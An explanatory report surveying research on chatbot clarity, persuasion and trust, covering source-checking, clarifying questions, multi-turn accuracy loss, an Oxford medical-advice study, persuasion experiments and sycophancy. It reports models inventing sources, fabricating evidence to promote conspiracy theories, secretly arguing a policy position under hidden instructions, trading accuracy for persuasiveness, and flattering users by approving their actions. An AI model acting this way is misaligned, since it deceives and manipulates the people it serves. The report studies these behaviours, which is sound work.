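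The links in this experiment were also unusually good. Kim and colleagues found that all of them led to real, relevant pages, which tended to be accurate. When Theta was wrong, an accurate page could reveal the mistake, and 45 people wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer because the sources contradicted it. A link to a page that repeats the chatbot's mistake would instead reinforce it. Kim and colleagues cite other research showing that AI search tools often make statements their sources don't support and sometimes invent sources.

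Although participants were there to answer questions and had the links in front of them, 189 of the 308 never opened a source, while 45 did so every time they could. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked still got the right answer only 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who had links but didn't click. People chose whether to click, so the gap may partly reflect how careful they were. Sources also raised people's confidence in their final answers when Theta was wrong, from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale.

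Checking one part of an answer can also give false reassurance about the rest. Sánchez describes a case where Fable 5 combined accurate tables of numbers with invented explanations. A reader who checked a few numbers would have found them correct. Sánchez argues that each claim should come with a "receipt", a link to the specific evidence for it, rather than one list of sources for the whole answer. Someone would still have to check each source, but receipts would make it easier to see whether it supports the claim.

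Readers can sometimes catch a mistake without opening a source. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One put more than two-thirds of South Americans in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7 per cent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3 per cent of the time when it was consistent. The contradictions arose by chance in three questions, so something else about those questions may explain part of the difference.

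## What makes a conversation with an AI clear?

A conversation with a chatbot is clear if the user understands the answer and can act on it. People can feel that an answer is clear without understanding it, because smooth prose is easy to read even when the reader couldn't use what it says. Asking people to rate an answer's clarity measures only that feeling, so to find out whether the answer was clear, a researcher has to give them a task that depends on it, such as choosing between a doctor's appointment and an ambulance.

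A chatbot user, unlike the reader of a printed page, can add a missing detail or correct a misunderstanding. The evidence so far suggests that people and chatbots make poor use of this opportunity.

### Grice's maxims and common ground

The philosopher Paul Grice argued in "Logic and Conversation" (1975) that people who talk to each other normally assume that the other person is cooperating. He described four maxims that a cooperative speaker follows:

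- **Quantity:** give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
- **Quality:** don't say what you believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for.
- **Relation:** be relevant.
- **Manner:** avoid obscurity and ambiguity, and be brief and orderly.

Listeners use these maxims to work out what a speaker has left unsaid. If a friend tells you there is a pharmacy on the corner, you assume that it is open as far as she knows, because a closed one would be no use to you. A user who interprets a chatbot's answers the same way will assume that no warning is needed if the chatbot doesn't give one.

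A speaker can't judge what is relevant or how much to say without some idea of what the listener needs and already knows. In 1991, the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan described how people build this common ground. In their account, a remark becomes common ground only when the listener has shown that she understood it, for example by nodding, asking a sensible next question or repeating it back. How much evidence people need depends on the purpose, so they repeat a phone number digit by digit but don't check that a remark about the weather was understood.

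Suppose Maya's cake recipe calls for an oven at 350 degrees, and she asks a chatbot what to set hers to. The chatbot answers "180°C". That assumes the recipe is in Fahrenheit, which is very likely, and that her oven has no fan, which is much less certain. The answer is brief and relevant, and Maya finds it clear. But her oven has a fan and cooks faster at the same setting, so the cake comes out dry.

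Now suppose the chatbot first asks whether the oven has a fan. Maya says she doesn't think so. The chatbot recommends 180°C for an oven without a fan, and adds that a fan symbol on the dial would mean she needs a lower setting. Maya finds the symbol and tells the chatbot, which corrects the temperature to 160°C. She writes, "So 160, on the fan setting?", and it confirms.

The clarifying question alone would have led to the same dry cake. Maya caught the mistake because the chatbot stated its assumption in a form she could check. She had to send four messages instead of one to get the better result, which may be a lot of effort for baking a cake. A chatbot could also cover both cases in one line ("180°C, or 160°C with a fan"), but Maya thought she had no fan, so she would have picked the wrong temperature. Listing every case also gets unwieldy with more facts, since five yes-or-no facts make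 32 cases.

### What clarifying questions do to users

Chatbots increasingly ask questions before they answer. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how these questions affect the way people treat the answer. The researchers gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as buying a smart lock or planning a night in New York. Every decision had three parts, each with a fixed requirement and an open preference. For example, the lock had to be installed within a week, but participants could prefer to do it themselves or have someone else do it.

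Half the participants got the assistant's answer straight away, and the other half first answered two questions about their preferences. The assistant gave each participant three answers, one that met every requirement and two that each broke one. For example, it might suggest a lock that participants could install themselves, as they wanted, but that would take two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | Two questions first |
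|---|---|---|
| Accepted unchanged: answers that met every requirement | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted unchanged: answers that broke a requirement | 39% | 52% |
| Felt that the assistant understood what mattered to them (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfied with the assistant (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt a need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Average time spent reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
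| Average time spent judging it | 81 seconds | 60 seconds |

The questions made people more likely to accept both good and bad answers. In the experiment, where two-thirds of the answers were bad, people accepted about five more good answers and nine more bad ones in every hundred. If an assistant met every requirement nine times in ten and people reacted the same way, they would accept about 14 more good answers and one more bad one. Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the answers fitted people's preferences better. Requests for changes based on preference fell from 19 to 11 per cent.

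People who answered questions spent about 46 seconds less on each answer once it arrived. Zheng and colleagues did not analyse how long the questions took, so the experiment doesn't show whether people saved time overall.

The questions did the most harm on the topics they covered. Participants accepted 60 per cent of the answers with a mistake in a part the assistant had asked about, and 43 per cent of those with a mistake in the part it had not. Perhaps a topic feels settled once someone has asked about it, or perhaps people were pleased to see their own choice reflected in the paragraph. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Several of the differences are only just statistically significant, so the result needs repeating. LLMs had generated the paragraphs in advance, so the experiment doesn't test whether questions help a model give a more accurate answer.

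### When a request is spread over several messages

A clarifying question also spreads the user's request over several messages, and models handle such requests worse. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured this effect with 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations. They took tasks that models do well when given all the information at once, broke each into pieces, and had another model play a user who revealed at most one piece per message.

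In one task, the user first asks how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. He therefore gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will probably give an answer of three hours, which it then has to abandon.

Scores dropped by 39 per cent on average across six kinds of task. When the models got all the pieces in one bulleted list, they kept 95 per cent of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the drop. Most of the drop came from inconsistency. When a model repeated the same task ten times, its good runs (the 90th percentile) were only somewhat worse than before, but the gap between its good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100.

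Laban and colleagues found that models often answered too early, filled the gaps with assumptions and then relied on their own earlier answers. Longer replies contained more assumptions. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) later tested part of this explanation directly. When the researchers deleted the models' earlier replies from the conversation, the models recovered some of their accuracy on maths problems.

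Newer models still have the problem, though less of it in programming. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onward and found a drop of 33 per cent, with some models losing only 10 to 20 per cent on Python tasks. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, ran a similar test on eight models, including these two:

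| Correct answers | GPT-5.6 Luna, one message | GPT-5.6 Luna, several messages | Claude Sonnet 5, one message | Claude Sonnet 5, several messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 96% | 93% | 97% | 88% |
| School maths | 95% | 77% | 95% | 65% |
| Giving commands to other software | 87% | 41% | 95% | 51% |
| Querying a database | 94% | 43% | 94% | 42% |

On the database task, five of the eight models scored between 42 and 43 per cent when the request came in pieces, even though they differ a good deal in ability. Some feature of the test, such as scoring only the final reply, may therefore explain part of the drop. Higher scores are possible in this form, since extra training raised one of the five to 64 per cent.

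Chen and colleagues also had the simulated user suggest a change and then reject it. For example, someone working out the cost of four bags might ask about buying two, then decide to keep to four. Accuracy fell by a further 8 percentage points, even though the task had not changed. In 60 per cent of the new errors, the final answer contained the rejected idea. Discussing a requirement without proposing a change lowered accuracy by 4 points.

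In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), models did worse over several messages even when they could look up documents, partly because splitting up a question changes which documents the search finds. Summarising seems to suffer least, as it was the most stable task in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), where all five models lost accuracy.

Restating the whole request helps when a user has given it in pieces. On four of Laban's tasks, GPT-4o, now an old model, averaged 93 per cent when the request came in a single message, 59 per cent when it came in pieces, and 77 per cent when it came in pieces and the user repeated everything at the end. The researchers recommend asking the model to summarise all the requests so far and starting a new chat with that summary. A chatbot that has asked clarifying questions could similarly restate the full request before it answers, which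 would also let the user correct any misunderstanding.

### The Oxford study of medical advice

The users in these tests were models that always supplied every necessary fact in the end. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026), an Oxford-led experiment, used real people. Between August and October 2024, 1,298 UK adults imagined themselves in everyday medical situations, such as being a student who suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema. They chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that led to their choice.

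Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, and four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group who could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, usually the National Health Service website.

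| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

According to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, participants who used a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases, compared with 47 per cent for the control group. Participants with a model chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2 per cent of cases, no better than the control group.

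The conversations therefore lost information in both directions. On average, the models named a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time when they had the full scenario, but 69 per cent of the time in conversation. The participants then passed on only about half of the relevant conditions the models had named.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts and found that in 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information. The participant added symptoms later in only seven of those 16. One person with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model was likely to mention. Such questions may explain part of the drop from 95 to 69 per cent, because the researchers had asked the models outright for all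 relevant conditions. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of real health conversations with chatbots, found that users also leave out context and ask leading questions.

Two participants described the same emergency, bleeding around the brain, to GPT-4o. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and pain from light. GPT-4o told one of them, "You might be experiencing a migraine or tension headache", and suggested resting in a dark room (quoted in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, 2026). It told the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues treat this as an example of inconsistency, but only the second person had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is a classic sign of such bleeding and something a doctor would have asked about. The first reply was still bad, because the three symptoms together can also mean meningitis.

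Participants had trouble picking out the right suggestions from the models' replies. The models mentioned 2.21 possible conditions per conversation on average, of which 34 per cent were relevant. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7 per cent were relevant, little better than picking from the models' suggestions at random. The models sometimes made this harder. In two of the 30 transcripts, a model began with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones as the participant gave more details. Another conversation included both part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number. Some conversations recovered, as when a participant corrected Llama 3's misreading of kidney stone symptoms.

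Participants' opinions were a poor guide to how much the chatbot had helped. Those who used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend LLMs to friends and family for medical purposes, although they had been worse at identifying the condition.

The participants weren't ill, and frightened patients might describe their symptoms either more or less carefully than they did. The models are also old, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with current ones. A stronger model might ask for the missing symptom, or it might just give a better answer to an incomplete question. Simulated patients wouldn't settle the matter, because when Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with an LLM, its success on a given scenario was unrelated to real people's. It named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time. The tests by Laban and by Chen may have the same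 weakness.

Two studies of real patients' questions suggest that the problem persists in newer models, though neither repeats the Oxford design. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on patients' opening questions to 59.0 on their first follow-ups, but follow-up questions may be harder. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) used an AI model to judge real health conversations from four countries. The share of high-risk answers rose with each major version from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. However, each version answered different people's questions, so newer versions may have received more dangerous ones.

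### Short answers and missing conditions

A chatbot that followed Grice's maxim of manner would answer briefly, in plain words and in a sensible order. This is probably good advice, but these experiments provide little evidence that it helps people understand the answers. Bean and colleagues did not vary the wording of the answers, and Zheng and colleagues kept theirs at about 200 words. Steyvers and colleagues found that shorter explanations made people less confident in an answer, which is different from understanding it less. Laban's finding about long replies is a reason for the chatbot to be brief while the user is still explaining the request, because a short reply leaves less room for assumptions. However, that finding is about the model's accuracy, not the reader's comprehension.

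Shortening an answer can also remove a condition that the reader needs. Suppose a shop takes back earbuds within 30 days unless the buyer has opened the box. "You can return them within 30 days" is shorter and plainer than the full rule, but a cyclist who read it and wanted to try the earbuds on the road would open the box and lose her right to a refund. She could still repeat the answer correctly, so a quiz about the text would miss the problem. Asking her what she plans to do would reveal it.

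A qualification is worth including if it would change what some readers do. "Unless you have opened the box" would, but "policies may vary" mostly wouldn't, because it gives them nothing to act on. When an answer has many useful qualifications, the chatbot can ask which ones apply and leave out the rest. If Zheng and colleagues are right, though, people will then check those parts of the answer less carefully.

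Doctors and nurses use a method called teach-back, in which they ask patients to explain in their own words what they are going to do. A chatbot could do the same at the end of a conversation about something important. The Oxford participant with the headache would have replied that he was going to lie down in a dark room, but his reply would have helped only if the chatbot had then asked how the headache began.

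## What makes a conversation with an AI persuasive?

A conversation with a chatbot is persuasive if it changes what someone believes or which policies they favour. In most experiments, chatbots were most persuasive when they supported their arguments with many specific facts, and people were poor at noticing when the facts were false. But most of these experiments paid people to argue with a chatbot, which few people do in ordinary life.

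### How researchers measure persuasion

Researchers usually ask people to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, let them chat with an AI that argues for one side, and then ask for the rating again. They also assign some people at random to a control group, which has no persuasive conversation. The effect is the difference between the groups at the end, usually adjusted for where people started:

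persuasive effect = average final rating after persuasion − average final rating in the control group

The control group shows how much ratings would have changed anyway, for instance because people reconsidered a hasty first answer. An effect of ten points is an average, so it could mean that everyone moved by ten points, or that a fifth of people moved by fifty and the rest didn't move.

The same result can look large or small depending on the scale. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), people talked to a chatbot that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. One conversation moved opinion by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, or 0.36 standard deviations. When the researchers treated one of their questions as a vote, the conversation moved the result by 21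 percentage points, probably because many people started close to the line between yes and no.

A chatbot can persuade people who have fairly low trust in AI, although trust seems to help. Persuasion is a change in someone's view of a claim, whereas trust is an attitude towards the speaker. A juror may distrust a lawyer and still accept what the lawyer's documents show. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) pooled three experiments in which an AI argued against conspiracy theories that participants believed. Each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale was associated with a further 2.1-point fall in belief on a 100-point scale. But even among people whose trust was one standard deviation below average, the AI reduced belief by 10.7 points compared with the control group.

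### Size, further training and prompts

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran the largest experiments on what makes a model persuasive. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. The average version of the AI moved people 9.4 points towards its side. The researchers varied the model's size, its further training, its instructions and what it knew about the user:

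| Change | Extra points of persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in the first stage of training | 1.59 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several drafts (open models) | 2.32 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several drafts (commercial models) | 0.63 |
| Training open models to imitate persuasive conversations | 0.26 (not significant) |
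| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.43 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, so the 3.5-point difference in their persuasiveness probably comes from how OpenAI trained them further. This difference is larger than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computation. Among models that the companies had trained further by their own methods, larger ones were not reliably more persuasive.

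The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's mind. The AI then wrote at least 12 drafts of every reply and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group that can't afford a leading model could therefore make a small model about as persuasive.

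Personalisation increased persuasion less than many people had feared. In an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, the model sometimes received the user's starting opinion and her reasons for it, and in some versions also her age, gender and politics. Personalisation added 0.43 points to the 8.5 points measured without it. But a chatbot without this information can still read the user's messages and answer her objections. The 0.43 points therefore reflect only the effect of the extra information, and some of the benefit of tailoring may already be included in the 8.5 points.

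Conversations were also more persuasive than a written message. A 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved readers by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people 3.6 points more than the message did.

### More claims, but less accurate ones

The researchers gave each model one of eight prompts. One prompt told the model only to be as persuasive as it could, and this moved people by 8.34 points. The most successful prompt told the model to present facts and evidence, and this moved people by 10.60 points. Two methods that human campaigners use did worse than the plain instruction. One was to draw out people's views at length before arguing, and the other was to recast the argument in terms of the listener's moral values.

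Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the checkable factual claims in more than 91,000 conversations. Prompts that produced more claims per conversation tended to persuade more, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. Differences in the number of claims per conversation accounted for 44 per cent of the differences in persuasion between all the versions of the AI they tested.

An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of two professionals, rated 81 per cent of the models' claims as more accurate than not. But the most persuasive prompt, which called for facts and evidence, also made some models less accurate. With the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62 per cent of claims were accurate under this prompt, compared with 78 per cent under the others. This prompt also led the model to make more than 25 claims per conversation, up from fewer than ten. Users therefore received roughly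 15 accurate claims and 10 inaccurate ones, compared with at most about 8 accurate and 2 inaccurate under the other prompts, so they may have both learned more and been misled more.

Greater persuasiveness also came with lower accuracy in other comparisons. The March version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the August one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. Picking the most persuasive draft lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 points.

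The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it was no more persuasive than before. This is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But versions of the AI that made more false claims were also no more persuasive than others that made the same total number of claims. The false claims more likely appeared because a model that has to make a great many claims runs out of well-supported ones.

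Asking for facts does not always make a model more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the same prompt to four models and found no overall gain. On immigration, the models shifted the share of people who supported a policy by 19.6 percentage points with the prompt and 21.0 with a plain instruction to persuade. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.9 and 13.3. GPT-4.1 did clearly worse with the prompt (12.7 against 17.1), while the other three models did slightly better. Perhaps some models already argue mainly from facts without being asked, which would explain why the prompt added little, but not why it made GPT-4.1 less persuasive.

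### AI against expert persuaders

If people respond mainly to the amount of information, an AI should have an advantage over any human, because it can recall and type facts much faster. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of people, including 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. The people they tried to persuade were not told whether they were writing to a human or an AI.

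| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row shows the results for 43 of the debaters, who came back for about eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI, saw how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the other person, and could look up what the AI would have written in their place. They improved by about one point, which could be due to chance.

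Hackenburg and colleagues also tested the AI with limits on its message length and speed. Without limits, it wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second. With them, it aimed for about 51 words, to match the debaters, and took about 92 seconds to reply. The limits reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points, making it about as persuasive as the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.7 points behind to 1.6 ahead). The number of claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

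The researchers assigned the limits at random, so the results are good evidence that the AI's advantage depends on how much it can write in the time available. They are weaker evidence that the advantage comes from the number of claims, because a shorter message also has less room for examples, explanations and replies to objections, and a slower one gives the reader more time to think of a counterargument.

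Two other findings suggest that claims contribute to persuasion. The limits reduced people's ratings of the arguments' strength and of how much they had learned by nearly 12 points out of 100, but reduced their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood by only 6 or 7. Across 13 groups of humans and AIs, the number of claims per conversation (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in persuasion. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. But the number of claims was not randomly assigned, and persuaders who make more claims may be better in other ways.

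The debaters' figures don't fit a simple theory that making more claims is more persuasive. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54 per cent rise, so the coached debaters must have made between four and five. The slowed AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive than they were. The fast AI made three times as many claims as the slowed AI and was 4.2 points more persuasive, so the slowed AI should have beaten the debaters by three or four points. Either the debaters chose better arguments, or something else about them made up the difference.

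Even if claims do cause persuasion, they could do so in several ways. Each claim might persuade a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include an argument that matters to a particular reader. Readers might also take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case without weighing any of them. Hackenburg and colleagues say that their data cannot distinguish between these explanations. A cleaner test would vary only the number of claims, keeping message length and speed the same.

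### Length and facts in conversations about conspiracy theories

Costello and colleagues came closer to separating length from content. They asked US adults to describe a conspiracy theory that they believed and explain why, and had GPT-4 argue against it over three messages. Before the conversation, people rated the probability that their theory was true at 82 out of 100 on average. The researchers ran a baseline version and several variations, including these two:

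- **Concise:** the AI kept its replies as short as it could while still being persuasive.
- **No facts:** the AI said that the theory was false, but had to persuade without evidence, counterarguments or reasoning.

| | Baseline | Concise | No facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 333 | 137 | 129 |
| AI's words per conversation | 1,226 | 588 | 829 |
| Claims per conversation | 26.5 | 17.7 | 7.2 |
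| Claims per 100 words | 2.15 | 3.02 | 0.87 |
| Specific factual claims per 100 words | 1.02 | 1.34 | 0.08 |
| Fall in belief (points out of 100) | 10.9 | 13.8 | 3.8 |

Length does not explain how persuasive each version was. The concise version used half as many words as the baseline and was not detectably less persuasive. The version without facts used 41 per cent more words than the concise one but had little more than a quarter of its effect. When GPT-4 had to be brief, it kept most of its evidence and cut the friendly remarks.

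The prompt for the version without facts banned reasoning as well as evidence. In that version, one participant believed that the US government had faked the moon landing, and the AI told him the theory was "like a thrilling book or movie that draws you in". In other versions, the AI could point out that the Apollo flag had a rod along its top edge to hold it out, a fact that also explains something believers find suspicious. The experiment therefore shows that evidence and reasoning together matter, but not how much each contributes.

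The evidence also doesn't settle whether claims per conversation or claims per hundred words matter more. The concise version made fewer claims per conversation than the baseline but more per hundred words, and it worked at least as well. The slowed AI in the contest with debaters also made fewer claims per conversation and, by a rough calculation, more per hundred words (about 3.4 against 1.9), yet it worked worse. Neither measure predicts both results. Diminishing returns might explain the difference, because the slowed AI's cut from 37 claims to 12 was much bigger than the concise version's cut from 26.5 to 17.7. The concise group was also small enough that a modest loss could have gone undetected, with estimates running from 1.5 points worse than the baseline to 6.9 points better. Or perhaps only the few facts that answer a believer's own reasons make much difference.

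Other variations made no detectable difference. The AI was about as persuasive when it tried to inform people instead of persuading them, when the researchers presented the conversation as a debate, and when they warned people that it would try to change their minds. These comparisons could reliably detect only large differences, of about six or seven points. However, a fuller disclosure of intent halved the effect in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.

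A second experiment with 903 people used GPT-5.2. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation, 11.8 after a single message written for that person, and 1.4 after a conversation about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs. So most of the effect did not require back-and-forth.

### Do these effects last, and do they occur in ordinary use?

Participants in paid experiments have agreed to read what the chatbot writes, but other people can stop whenever they like. In the 2025 experiments on political issues, participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, yet they stayed for an average of seven exchanges and nine minutes, so they evidently found the conversations interesting. But people who sign up for surveys may be unusually patient, and Hackenburg and colleagues themselves question how many other people would choose to have a long political argument with an AI.

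Velez and colleagues tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. They built a general-purpose chatbot for 3,160 registered voters from three US states, who used it for their own purposes and were paid to have at least ten conversations a week. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot was secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which produced the shift of 0.36 standard deviations described above. Eight weeks of secret persuasion produced a shift of 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth as much. That was about one percentage point in the imaginary vote.

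Much of the difference arose because the chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people in the secret-persuasion group never saw it mentioned. But even among people who received the argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068. A passing mention is much less persuasive than a full argument. A typical secret attempt included 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The secret attempts also led users to find the chatbot more biased and made them less willing to recommend it.

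This is strong evidence that a company would struggle to change many minds by slipping remarks into conversations about other things. It is weaker evidence about people who ask a chatbot for its view of a policy and then discuss it, because they start the kind of conversation that persuades. Such people are a minority. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, showing that in the last week of September 2026 about 5.75 per cent of US conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and about 0.5 per cent were about elections or voting.

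The effects also fade. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 5 to 10 months after the contest with expert persuaders, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. Even a small effect is hard to explain as people giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted if it lasts for months. Changes in beliefs about conspiracies may last longer. Costello and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment of theirs, the fall in belief had changed little after two months. Perhaps this is because new political messages weaken an opinion about a policy, whereas someone who has learned about the rod in the flag has no reason to forget it.

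Another objection is that researchers choose subjects on which people have no firm views. Velez and colleagues picked basic income partly for that reason, and expect smaller effects on more divisive issues. The conspiracy experiments are the best evidence against this objection, because their participants were already convinced. Belief fell even in the most convinced fifth, and by 8 points among people who called the theory very important to their view of the world. In the contest with expert persuaders, 48 per cent of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to humans. These results do not show that a chatbot could easily change someone's party loyalty, which rests on more than a few factual beliefs.

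People can also change their opinion on a survey without giving anything up. To test behaviour, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, people gave 21.3 pence more after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 and 6.6 pence more after talking to fundraisers from a firm that had long worked for the charity. Neither effect was detectable when the researchers repeated the offer about four and a half months later. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizeable effects on political behaviour. But according to Hackenburg and colleagues, that research found that the conversations with the most information, which change opinions best, are less effective at getting people to act. Claim density may therefore explain changes in opinion better than changes in behaviour.

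### Correcting false beliefs and spreading them

People usually can't tell true claims from invented ones during a conversation. In the contest with expert persuaders, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 is none and 1 is perfect). An AI that persuades by supplying facts can therefore use the same method to argue for either side.

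Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. In one experiment, GPT-4o was allowed to invent evidence, and in another, with different participants, it had to use only accurate claims.

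| | Allowed to invent evidence | Told to use only accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Change in belief when the AI argued for the theory | +11.9 | +4.6 |
| Change in belief when the AI argued against it | −12.9 | −11.0 |
| Share of claims that were false when arguing for | 22.8% | 5.9% |
| Share of claims that were false when arguing against | 4.5% | 4.0% |

When GPT-4o was allowed to invent evidence, it was about as good at spreading the theories as at correcting them. Instructing it to be accurate made it roughly two-thirds less effective at spreading them, but little or no less effective at correcting them. The drop was partly because GPT-4o did not promote the theory in about 15 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to. In many of these, it began to set out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory.

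The remaining 4.6 points show the limits of checking claims one by one. An AI could truthfully tell someone that NASA taped over its original recordings of the first moonwalk but leave out that good copies of the broadcast survive, and every sentence would pass a fact-check. Even when GPT-4o was free to invent evidence, the most accurate quarter of its conversations raised belief by 11.5 points, about as much as the rest.

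Misleading people did not make them trust AI less. In the first of the four experiments, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale among people the AI had misled, and by 0.37 among people it had corrected. Perhaps the misled group liked hearing that a theory they half believed was true. When Costello and colleagues pooled all four experiments and left out conversations where the model did not follow its instructions, trust was slightly higher after corrections. It is therefore unclear which kind of conversation earns more trust, but a drop in trust would not be a reliable sign that a chatbot had misled someone.

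Newer models differed in whether they would promote a theory when the researchers told them to. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theory by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points.

People were more careful about what they would say in public. After an AI argued against a theory, the proportion of people willing to share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. After Claude or Grok argued for one, that proportion rose by only about 9 points, which could be due to chance. When a second conversation explained which of GPT-4o's claims were false, people ended up believing the theory slightly less than they had at the start. The researchers gave this correction to everyone the AI had misled, straight after the experiment, but outside an experiment people would first have to suspect that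 they needed one.

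## Why do warm and agreeable chatbots win trust, and how does training produce them?

People tend to trust a chatbot more when it takes their side, even if they are in the wrong. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of answers, so training can make chatbots more likely to side with users. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

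Warmth is a matter of tone, so a chatbot can disagree warmly ("I can see why you were hurt, but I think you owe her an apology") or agree coldly ("Your decision was justified"). An experiment that varied warmth and agreement separately suggests that agreement increases trust more than warmth does.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, on three collections of text in which people describe something they have done or might do. An AI judge sorted the replies by whether they explicitly approved or disapproved of the action.

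| What the models responded to | Humans approved | Models approved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for general advice | 39% | about 87% |
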